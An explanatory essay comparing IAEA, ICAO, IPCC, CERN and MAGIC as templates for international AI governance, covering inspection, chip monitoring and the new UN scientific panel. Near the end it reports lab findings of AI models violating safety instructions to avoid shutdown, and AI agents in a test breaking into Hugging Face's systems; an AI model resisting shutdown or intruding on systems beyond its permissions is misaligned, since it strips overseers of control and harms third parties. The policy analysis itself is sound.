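# The IAEA model for AI compared with the IPCC, ICAO, CERN and MAGIC

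## The organizations proposed as templates for AI

Since 2023, governments, AI companies and scholars have proposed dozens of designs for a new international body to oversee artificial intelligence. Most are modeled on an organization that already governs another technology or problem. They usually address frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the prospect that it will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.

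Four existing organizations are often proposed as templates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps states use nuclear energy peacefully and inspects their civilian nuclear sites to check that no material goes to weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate science for 195 member states but does no research itself (IPCC, 2024). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency established by a 1944 convention, sets technical and safety standards for international flight and audits how its 193 member states apply them. The European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN) is a joint venture of governments that runs the world's largest particle physics laboratory.

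### How the debate began

On 22 May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about AI systems dramatically more capable than AGI. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build such systems. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would carry on without licences or audits. The founders thought that tracking computing power and energy use offered some hope of making this work. They wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

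The post gives little institutional detail and doesn't specify which states would belong or what would happen to a state that refused inspectors. It also suggests a quite different arrangement, in which major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join.

Three weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea while presenting a policy brief on online disinformation. A reporter asked whether the UN should convene a discussion of AI, and Guterres said he was favourable to an agency inspired by the IAEA, according to the United Nations transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. Pressed to expand, he praised the IAEA as a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, "even if limited", and added that only member states could create such an agency. Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI wanted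 inspectors who could hold back a deployment, whereas Guterres favoured a source of expertise with modest rule-making powers. In the same briefing he doubted that fixed norms could keep up with the faster-moving parts of the technology.

By then, the chair of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, a government AI safety team, had also proposed a project modelled on CERN, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. At the end of the year, Siegele's *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, an article for The Economist's preview of 2024, named ICAO, CERN and the IAEA as the "preferred templates" and described them as a standards-setter, a research outfit and a nuclear cop. Siegele also noted that such bodies are slow to start: ICAO held decades of discussions before it began to set air-traffic rules, and the IAEA worked out of a Vienna hotel until 1979. Microsoft's *Global Governance*,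 a collection of lessons for AI, has chapters on all three, as well as on the IPCC and on the bodies that oversee international finance.

### Seven functions behind the names

The most complete survey of the proposals is *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI. It covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions, 35 existing or historical examples that writers often invoke, and 24 more that writers had rarely used but that Maas and Villalobos considered promising. Some of the proposals long predate the OpenAI post. For example, France and Canada proposed an IPCC-like panel on AI in 2018. The review sorts the proposals and examples into seven models by the institution's purpose.

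| Model | What such a body does | Examples in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts know, without prescribing policy | IPCC; the UN-linked biodiversity panel |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Gives states a forum in which to agree on a response | UN climate conferences, G7, G20, OECD |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules; may certify or monitor | ICAO, IAEA, the World Trade Organization |
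| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevents the production, spread or reckless use of a dangerous technology | IAEA, above all its inspection department; arms control treaties |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Gives early warning and coordinates the reaction | Financial Stability Board; the IAEA's 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents |
| International joint research | Pools money and talent in one programme, sometimes with a monopoly | CERN, the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project |
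| Distribution of benefits and access | Brings a technology to states that lack it | Gavi, which funds vaccines; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |

ICAO, the IPCC and CERN each illustrate one model. The IAEA illustrates four: coordination, enforcement, benefit sharing and, as one of the rarely used examples, emergency response. So two people who call for "an IAEA for AI" can want bodies with little in common.

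The proposals modelled on the IAEA that Maas and Villalobos collect differ widely. Nindler wants an enforcement agency that drafts safety protocols and could, in extreme cases, call on the UN Security Council to authorize force. Chesterman's agency would enforce a few prohibitions, chiefly on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and on AI that nobody can contain. It would also trace whoever was responsible for a "rogue" system and warn states early of an emergency. Stafford and Trager focus on a different part of the IAEA, the network through which countries with mature nuclear programmes pass knowledge to beginners. In their version, the leader in AI would share technology with states that have little hope of catching up, and those states would drop out of the race. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, ask for a single agency to handle both control and sharing.

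Besides carrying out inspections, the IAEA has a mission that includes transferring nuclear technology to developing members and developing safety standards. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy on the condition that they accept inspections. An AI proposal that copies only the inspections therefore leaves out much of what persuaded states to accept them.

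A single row of the table can also cover different kinds of proposal. The joint research model includes both open laboratories in the style of CERN and the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Under the MAGIC proposal, one international facility would do all advanced AI development, and an agreed moratorium would keep everyone else below a set amount of training computation.

Maas and Villalobos distinguish five routes to governing AI internationally. A powerful state can regulate at home in ways that also affect other countries. States can apply existing international law to AI as it stands, or adapt the institutions they have. The other two routes involve founding a new institution, either on an existing model or without precedent. The review concentrates on new institutions based on existing models, though Maas and Villalobos warn that this may not be the likely route. Governments now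 frequently prefer to extend existing norms and institutions, and the United States in particular has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. They think proposals based on organizations from the 1940s and 1950s often underestimate how much conditions have changed since.

According to the review, most of the proposals are vague and do not work out the specific features an institution would need. The count of 49 therefore shows how popular the idea had become by autumn 2023, but gives little indication of how many workable designs existed. The review does not always assess whether a given model achieves its aims.

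### Four bodies in place of seven models

A couple of months earlier, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had approached the same material in the opposite order. The group, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, first listed eight tasks that might need international action, from safety research to control over inputs such as chips, then asked which belonged together and arrived at four bodies.

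A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, as the IPCC does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents are ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that rates countries on their controls against money laundering. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them, as Gavi does with vaccines and the IAEA fuel bank does with uranium. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers, computing power and access to companies' models together in one place, like CERN, but would work only on safety.

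The IAEA is split again, this time between the Governance Organization and the Collaborative. The two schemes also treat ICAO differently. Maas and Villalobos treat coordination and enforcement as separate models, while Ho and colleagues put them in one organization and treat monitoring as a matter of degree. In the least intrusive form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO is in the middle because it checks whether governments have adopted and enforce the right rules. The most intrusive form is inspection of large data centres, which is partly analogous to what the IAEA does at nuclear sites. On this view, a standard-setter could grow into an inspectorate, and the choice between ICAO and the IAEA is about how intrusive to be. States will be less willing to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

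Unlike the longer list, the four-body scheme has no forum for political bargaining and no emergency service. Its version of CERN is also narrower than most, because the Collaborative develops frontier AI instead. The group does not claim that its division into four bodies is the best one. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a summary for Google DeepMind, Ho (2023) warned that AI will resemble none of the technologies behind the favourite analogies.

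### What the nuclear comparison is good for

That warning has become the standard objection to the IAEA template, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects its variants from 43 scholarly works. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private firms lead the field, AI advances faster than institutions can adapt, and governments have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the idea, and many conclude that copying any one institution would be a mistake.

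Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, arguing that much of its value does not depend on the two fields being alike. It provides concepts such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction to describe a standoff in which each power could sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. It also provides warnings, above all from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected as a device for locking in American dominance. The plan also widens the range of what people are willing to discuss, because it shows that great powers once took such an authority seriously. Hatz considers it useful in itself to find out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

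This is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker argument for the template. A government that wants to found an agency needs a workable design, and a rich source of concepts and warnings does not yet provide one. Hatz also selected works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, so the sample leans towards people who already thought the comparison was worth making.

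### The case against any single body

If no single template fits, AI may end up with several governing bodies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) observed that the search for a single institution had faded less than a year after the OpenAI post. It predicted a regime complex instead, meaning several overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with none in charge of the others. Climate change has a regime complex that includes UN treaties, the IPCC, dedicated funds, the development banks, the G20 and networks of cities.

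Klein and Patrick give three reasons why AI should be governed by a regime complex rather than a single organization. The work is too varied for one organization, since explaining the science to ministers has little to do with restraining military uses. Membership can vary with the task, so some arrangements can include all states, others a few like-minded states, and others companies or civil society groups. A regime complex can also start without a treaty, which matters because ratification is slow and, for many AI issues, won't be achievable for years.

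They acknowledge that without central coordination, efforts overlap or leave gaps, and it becomes harder to hold governments to account. A state that dislikes one forum can turn to another or set up a rival, a particular temptation for the United States and China. They cite cyberspace as a warning, since discord among the major powers has left its governance fragmented.

Klein and Patrick's argument is strong as a prediction. They expected a scientific body to come first, because its task is relatively technical, and the UN has since created a scientific panel on AI. The argument is weaker as a reason to stop debating templates, because each part of a regime complex still has to follow some design. They rate collective security against dangerous AI as the hardest function, and OpenAI wanted a body like the IAEA to perform it. A cluster of voluntary forums could develop without providing that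 security.

### Four questions for every template

We can learn little about the proposed bodies from their names, so it is more useful to ask the same questions about each one, whether it would stand alone or be part of a larger group of institutions.

The IPCC publishes reports, ICAO sets standards, the IAEA issues findings on whether states have kept their commitments, and CERN conducts research. Only some of these activities could stop anyone from training a dangerous system.

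The IAEA, IPCC, ICAO and CERN answer to governments, but private companies build most frontier AI. A new body must either oversee the companies directly, as OpenAI suggested, or work through the states that regulate them.

The proposed organizations differ in what they require from states and companies. A scientific panel may need only data and experts' time. A joint laboratory needs money, staff and access to models. Inspectors need access to data centres, and Ho and colleagues note that states may fear this would expose their secrets. MAGIC would require everyone outside it to give up the right to build the most advanced systems.

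States can close their airspace to airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO's standards, and Ho and colleagues suggest import restrictions on AI as the equivalent. The IAEA can report a noncompliant state to the UN Security Council. The IPCC does not penalize governments that ignore it.

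## IAEA inspection compared with ICAO standard setting

The IAEA and ICAO both check that states keep to agreed rules. IAEA inspectors go into nuclear plants and measure the material themselves, while ICAO's auditors examine the government office that supervises the airlines. An AI agency built like the IAEA would inspect data centres, and one built like ICAO would audit the national AI regulator.

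### How nuclear safeguards work

A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material. It first declares how much it has, where it is and how the plants that handle it are designed. From then on the plants keep accounts, and the government reports receipts, shipments and losses to the agency. Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory. They also seal containers and install cameras so they do not have to remeasure everything on the next visit.

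The accounting comes down to one sum:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant started with 100 kg of plutonium, received 20 kg and shipped 15 kg, its books should show 105 kg. If inspectors then measure 104.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. Measurements always contain some error, so the difference is rarely zero. To tell a harmless gap from a dangerous one, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. The IAEA aims to detect within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing, because a state could turn it into weapon parts in weeks.

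The method is less reliable at large plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At such plants, the agency has to rely on seals, cameras and resident inspectors as well as accounting records.

When inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board can call on the state to correct the problem, and it reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council. It can also withdraw the agency's technical help. Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA has no further power to punish anyone. Other governments have to decide what to do with its findings.

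### What inspectors could count in AI

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to plutonium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips are easier to control in one respect, because their supply chain depends on fewer manufacturers. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

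A compute threshold would replace the 8 kg. Belfield reports that 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, had become the usual figure. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ of these a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A developer trying to reach the threshold in 90 days would need about 32,000 H100s. Together they would draw more than 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

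Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting plutonium, however. Plutonium in a sealed container stays as it is, but a chip in a declared data centre can serve customers one week and train a forbidden system the next, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. This protects trade secrets, but someone would still have to find out whether the work was permitted.

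The threshold is also less stable than the significant quantity. Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous computing power, and accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved sharply or developers could spread training over many sites.

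Inspectors could not count finished models. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* points out that software is much easier to copy or steal than a physical asset. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts show nothing missing. Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June 2023 that safeguards account for a material and AI has no equivalent material.

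Supporters of inspection can reply that an agency could monitor the production of models instead. This could work well in the months before and during a large training run, but it would be much less useful after a company has published the weights or a thief has copied them, especially for models small enough to run on rented computers.

### How ICAO sets standards and audits states

ICAO's Council, which the member states elect, adopts standards on matters from pilots' licences to runway markings by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. Each state then writes it into national law. A state that cannot or will not comply can remain in the system, but it must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO informs the other members.

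Since 1999 ICAO has run compulsory audits of how well states supervise aviation. The auditors check whether the national regulator has legal authority over airlines, employs enough qualified inspectors and follows up on the faults it finds. They also check how it issues licences. They may visit an airline or an airport to see how the regulator does its job there. ICAO scores each state and publishes a warning if a serious failing goes uncorrected, but it cannot fine a state or ground an airline.

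Other states can penalise a country that falls short of ICAO's standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators against those standards, and on 25 May 2021 it downgraded Mexico from Category 1 to Category 2 after finding that the Mexican regulator fell short in several areas. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines had to stop selling seats under their own flight codes on Mexican-operated planes. The FAA had not found any particular airline unsafe, but the Mexican airlines lost business, which gave their government a reason to act. Mexico reformed its aviation law, the FAA sent experts to help, and the FAA restored the Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023.

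### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed an AI version of this system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, an August 2023 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They call it jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for national oversight and certify the states that met them, but would not certify companies or AI systems itself. Certified states would refuse goods from an uncertified state if AI was used in the supply chain, and could also refuse to sell that state specialized chips. Certification could require states to take both measures, so that no member could have access to the others' markets while leaving enforcement to them.

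Trager and colleagues argue that this would expose fewer industrial secrets than inspections like the IAEA's, which is probably true of routine audits. The national regulator would see a company's test results and security arrangements, while the international auditors would see the regulator's legal powers, staff and procedures. No American official would need to enter a Chinese data centre, or the reverse. But auditors who read only procedures cannot tell whether a regulator catches violations. To find out, they would have to check some of its decisions against the evidence, which would expose some industrial secrets. IAEA rules also let states shield commercially sensitive details during some visits, so the two models differ less in secrecy than they first appear to.

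In exchange for the extra secrecy, the system depends on the national regulator. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A crash makes a regulator's failure visible, but a secret training run might not, and the government itself might be running it. Trager and colleagues confine their proposal to civilian AI, just as ICAO's founding convention excludes military aircraft, so a military AI project would fall outside the system.

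Trade penalties would also have less force against a state that leads in AI. Mexican airlines needed the American market far more than the United States needed them. If the United States or China failed an AI audit, its customers would have to give up some of the best systems available. Companies use AI in so many products that a ban on goods made with it could come close to a general embargo. Withholding chips would put more pressure on a state because so few firms make them, but cutting off the United States would require the cooperation of a supply chain that depends on American firms.

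Aviation does offer one example of smaller players influencing the leader. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA still maintained that it was safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. But the other regulators could point to a recent disaster, and airlines could fly different planes. A government that regarded its lead in AI as vital to national security would be much harder to influence. Certification would have more effect on countries further behind, which might otherwise attract developers with lax rules.

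### Objections to the nuclear template

The IAEA took decades to become the inspectorate that AI proposals copy. Its 1957 statute provided for safeguards mainly on material that the agency supplied or that states chose to submit. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their material. Inspectors still concentrated on what states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they were already visiting. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to undeclared locations in states that accept it.

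Belfield answers that an AI regime can start small and grow, as the nuclear regime did, even if this takes years or decades. But AI moves faster. The IAEA took four years to produce its first safeguards rules, while by Belfield's figures the computation used in training grew 10,000-fold in the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. A new agency could save some time by learning from the IAEA's mistakes. Iraq, for example, showed that inspecting only declared sites is not enough.

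The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts the strongest states. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them, and they accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily. But an AI agency would have to inspect the leaders in AI above all. A better precedent for inspecting them is the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles and inspected each other's sites without an international agency.

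Many critics doubt that governments would ever agree to such inspections. Bill Drexel and Michael Depp argued in *Foreign Policy* in June 2023 that AI regulation could not follow the path of nuclear controls. Wasil partly agrees, since nothing like Hiroshima has yet settled the argument over how dangerous AI is. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, is just as sceptical about a much narrower agreement to stop people using AI to create biological weapons. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, there is a case for preparing a design beforehand, since governments will have little time to do it then.

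Intrusive inspections can prevent agreement. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to the number of inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. They never agreed on a number. That summer they instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and allowed underground testing to continue. States could make a similar bargain over AI by limiting only the largest data centres, but smaller ones would go unchecked.

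Wasil is more concerned with what happens after inspectors find a violation. Iran ran a secret nuclear programme until whistleblowers revealed it. The IAEA investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, and the resulting sanctions led to negotiations. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018. When Wasil wrote in 2024, the deal was weak but had not quite collapsed. In September 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany brought the UN sanctions back.

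Wasil's other two cases involve the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can launch an inspection at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights for violating the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions. According to Wasil, the OPCW opened no official investigation into Russia.

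Referring the United States or China to the Security Council over AI would achieve nothing, because both have a veto there. Wasil still sees value in inspections, because trusted inspectors give governments facts to act on. Wasil also argues that an agreement would be worthwhile even if it lasted only long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced AI.

### An IAEA and a non-proliferation treaty for AI

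Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, proposes a way to enforce rules without the Security Council. It describes four institutions. Three would regulate frontier AI, and the fourth, an American-led partnership, would build it. National regulators would require companies to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, protect model weights and share the results of safety tests. In time they might also approve training and release in advance.

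An International AI Agency, Belfield's "IAEA for AI", would harmonize and monitor these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share benefits. Belfield would build it from the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The agency would begin with joint evaluations of frontier models, then develop safeguards and check whether states followed them, and finally trial inspections of data centres.

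A separate Secure Chips Agreement would serve the same function as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would bar states without a regulatory system certified by the agency from importing the most advanced chips. To enforce this, exporters would give each chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. Auditors would later check at random that chips were still where they should be, and manufacturers might eventually build security features into the hardware.

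Despite its name, Belfield's agency would at first resemble ICAO more than the IAEA, because it would judge national regulators and leave them to deal with companies. Its penalty would be stronger than ICAO's and faster than a Security Council resolution. But it would not be a credible threat against the countries that control the chip supply, because they would have to impose it on themselves. China might also see the agreement as American export controls under another name and reject it, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

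### The nuclear comparison in 2026

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, took up the comparison in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in TIME on 17 September 2026. They give less institutional detail than Belfield, but point out that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and call on it to do the same for AI.

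Four days later The Elders, whose members include Robinson, called on the United States and China to start negotiating common AI safety standards. The Elders cited the limits on nuclear weapons, the ban on chemical weapons and the repair of the ozone layer as evidence that leaders can do difficult things together, and added that cooperation should not aim to slow progress. Setting common standards is as much ICAO's work as the IAEA's.

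Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated to succeed Guterres, used stronger language, calling for AI to be regulated similarly to nuclear weapons, according to the AFP story in Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In the Lithuanian version of the interview, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she urged the United States and China to agree on the future of AI but did not propose a particular agency. She acknowledged that paralysis in the Security Council was a problem but did not commit to changing which countries hold a veto. Guterres asked the Council in November for a risk management framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

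Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was more doubtful. In July he told RIA Novosti, Russia's state news agency, that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said AI was so complex that it was almost impossible to take in what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone put it all "in one bag" and pretend to manage it. The article's headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), translates as "Grossi opposed global control over artificial intelligence", which is somewhat stronger than his words. He did favour a practical approach based on common criteria, and wanted to work with leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees.

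Grossi was also running for Secretary-General, as Arab News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) reported in August, so he had reason not to antagonize the major powers. His doubts still deserve weight because he has experience running inspections. His alternative is less developed. He compared it to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, but Rosatom is a Russian state corporation, while most leading AI companies are private. Their guarantees would be voluntary unless their governments were prepared to enforce them.

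## A scientific panel on the IPCC model

Rafael Grossi doubted that anyone could understand everything Russia, China and the United States were doing with AI. A new scientific panel could work on that problem without inspecting data centres. The IPCC has done something similar for climate change since 1988.

### How the IPCC works

Governments and observer organizations nominate scientists. The member governments elect the IPCC's Bureau, which chooses the authors. The authors assess the published literature and state their confidence in fixed terms. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second.

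Government delegates then meet the authors and approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version written for ministers, line by line and by consensus. Delegates can change the wording, but the authors can refuse a sentence that the full report does not support. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates cut figures that sorted countries' emissions by income, but the figures stayed in the full report. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke puts a full IPCC cycle at six to seven years and notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved every line can hardly dispute the findings when it later negotiates a treaty.

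The IPCC may work out what various cuts in emissions would cost and achieve, but it does not tell any country to make them. *International AI Institutions* quotes the IPCC's mantra, "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". IPCC reports are not binding, unlike the agreements that IAEA inspectors check.

### From the French and Canadian plan to a UN panel

The panel that France and Canada proposed in 2018 became the Global Partnership on AI rather than a body like the IPCC. The partnership started in 2020 with 15 members and mostly ran projects on topics such as responsible AI and the future of work. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's network of AI experts.

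Researchers continued to propose versions of the original idea, and *International AI Institutions* collects them. Kemp and colleagues wanted a full assessment every three years, with quick reports on particular issues in between. In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a scientific body that would advise governments on questions as basic as what AI is. Mulgan and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory that would go beyond the IPCC's role by also running a database of incidents, keeping a register of crucial AI systems and offering model laws.

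Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and in September 2024 its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended an international scientific panel on the IPCC model. The panel would survey AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks every year and report on urgent questions as they arose. The advisory body also wanted a regular policy dialogue among governments and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. It considered an international AI agency but decided against recommending one for the time being. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, it wrote, states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, which would be closer to the IAEA model.

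Member states accepted the panel and the dialogue that same month in the Global Digital Compact, but took almost another year to settle how much say governments should have over the panel. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts, which would have kept the IPCC's separate layers for governments and scientists. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, and that the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence. The North largely prevailed, and the General Assembly's resolution of 26 August 2025 does not provide for a council of states. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they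 left the panel to write its own.

### What the panel has produced

In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from the Secretary-General's shortlist. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and may also publish thematic briefs. The resolution that established the panel excludes military AI from its scope.

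The members first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. They also found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that AI models in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company pledges, and found that they rarely include ways to measure their effects. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it.

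A first thematic brief followed on 21 September. During a test at OpenAI between May and July, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel concluded that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It did not predict a severe loss of control. The United Nations' announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". By 20 November the panel had published another brief, on how countries can build the capacity to benefit from AI. Its main finding, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*,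 is that a country does not need to develop frontier models to benefit from AI.

### The International AI Safety Report

A separate group, also chaired by Bengio, had already been doing part of this work. It writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated people to advise them (Vietnam Investment Review, *International report maps AI safety landscape*, 2026). Like the IPCC, the group makes no specific policy recommendations.

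| | IPCC | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | One year | About one year |
| Role of governments | Nominate authors, review drafts, approve the summary line by line | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers |

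Both AI reports are published without government approval so that they can come out faster. The UN panel's claim to authority is that every state had a vote on its members. The Safety Report covers a narrower subject than the panel does and has a longer record.

In 2024, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommended that the UN build consensus among governments, slowly and on broad questions, while a smaller scientific group reported quickly on extreme risks. That division has since become less clear. The UN panel published its first report about three months after its first meeting, and its first brief was on loss of control, a risk the essay would have left to the smaller group. The panel's preliminary report also cites the Safety Report for several central points, including the evidence dilemma, so governments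 that find the same warning in both should not count it as two independent findings.

### How the objections have fared

Roberts argued that AI governance was too immature for an IPCC, because almost two decades of multilateral assessments had preceded the IPCC and experts agreed less about the risks of AI than about climate change. The UN panel has not disproved this. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel is mandated to document disagreement but published a consensus that obscured it, without a confidence scale like the IPCC's. Dignum had sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel.

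The complaint is fair about the panel's method, but it overgeneralizes about the content. The panel cites an American study that found a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, alongside Danish data that show almost no effect. It also lists questions it cannot yet answer, such as how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic.

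The IPCC did not start with a settled answer either. It did not report "a discernible human influence on global climate" until 1995, seven years after its founding. A panel can be useful while experts still disagree, as long as it shows where they disagree. Roberts's objection about time is harder to answer, since experts may not have seven years to reach agreement on AI.

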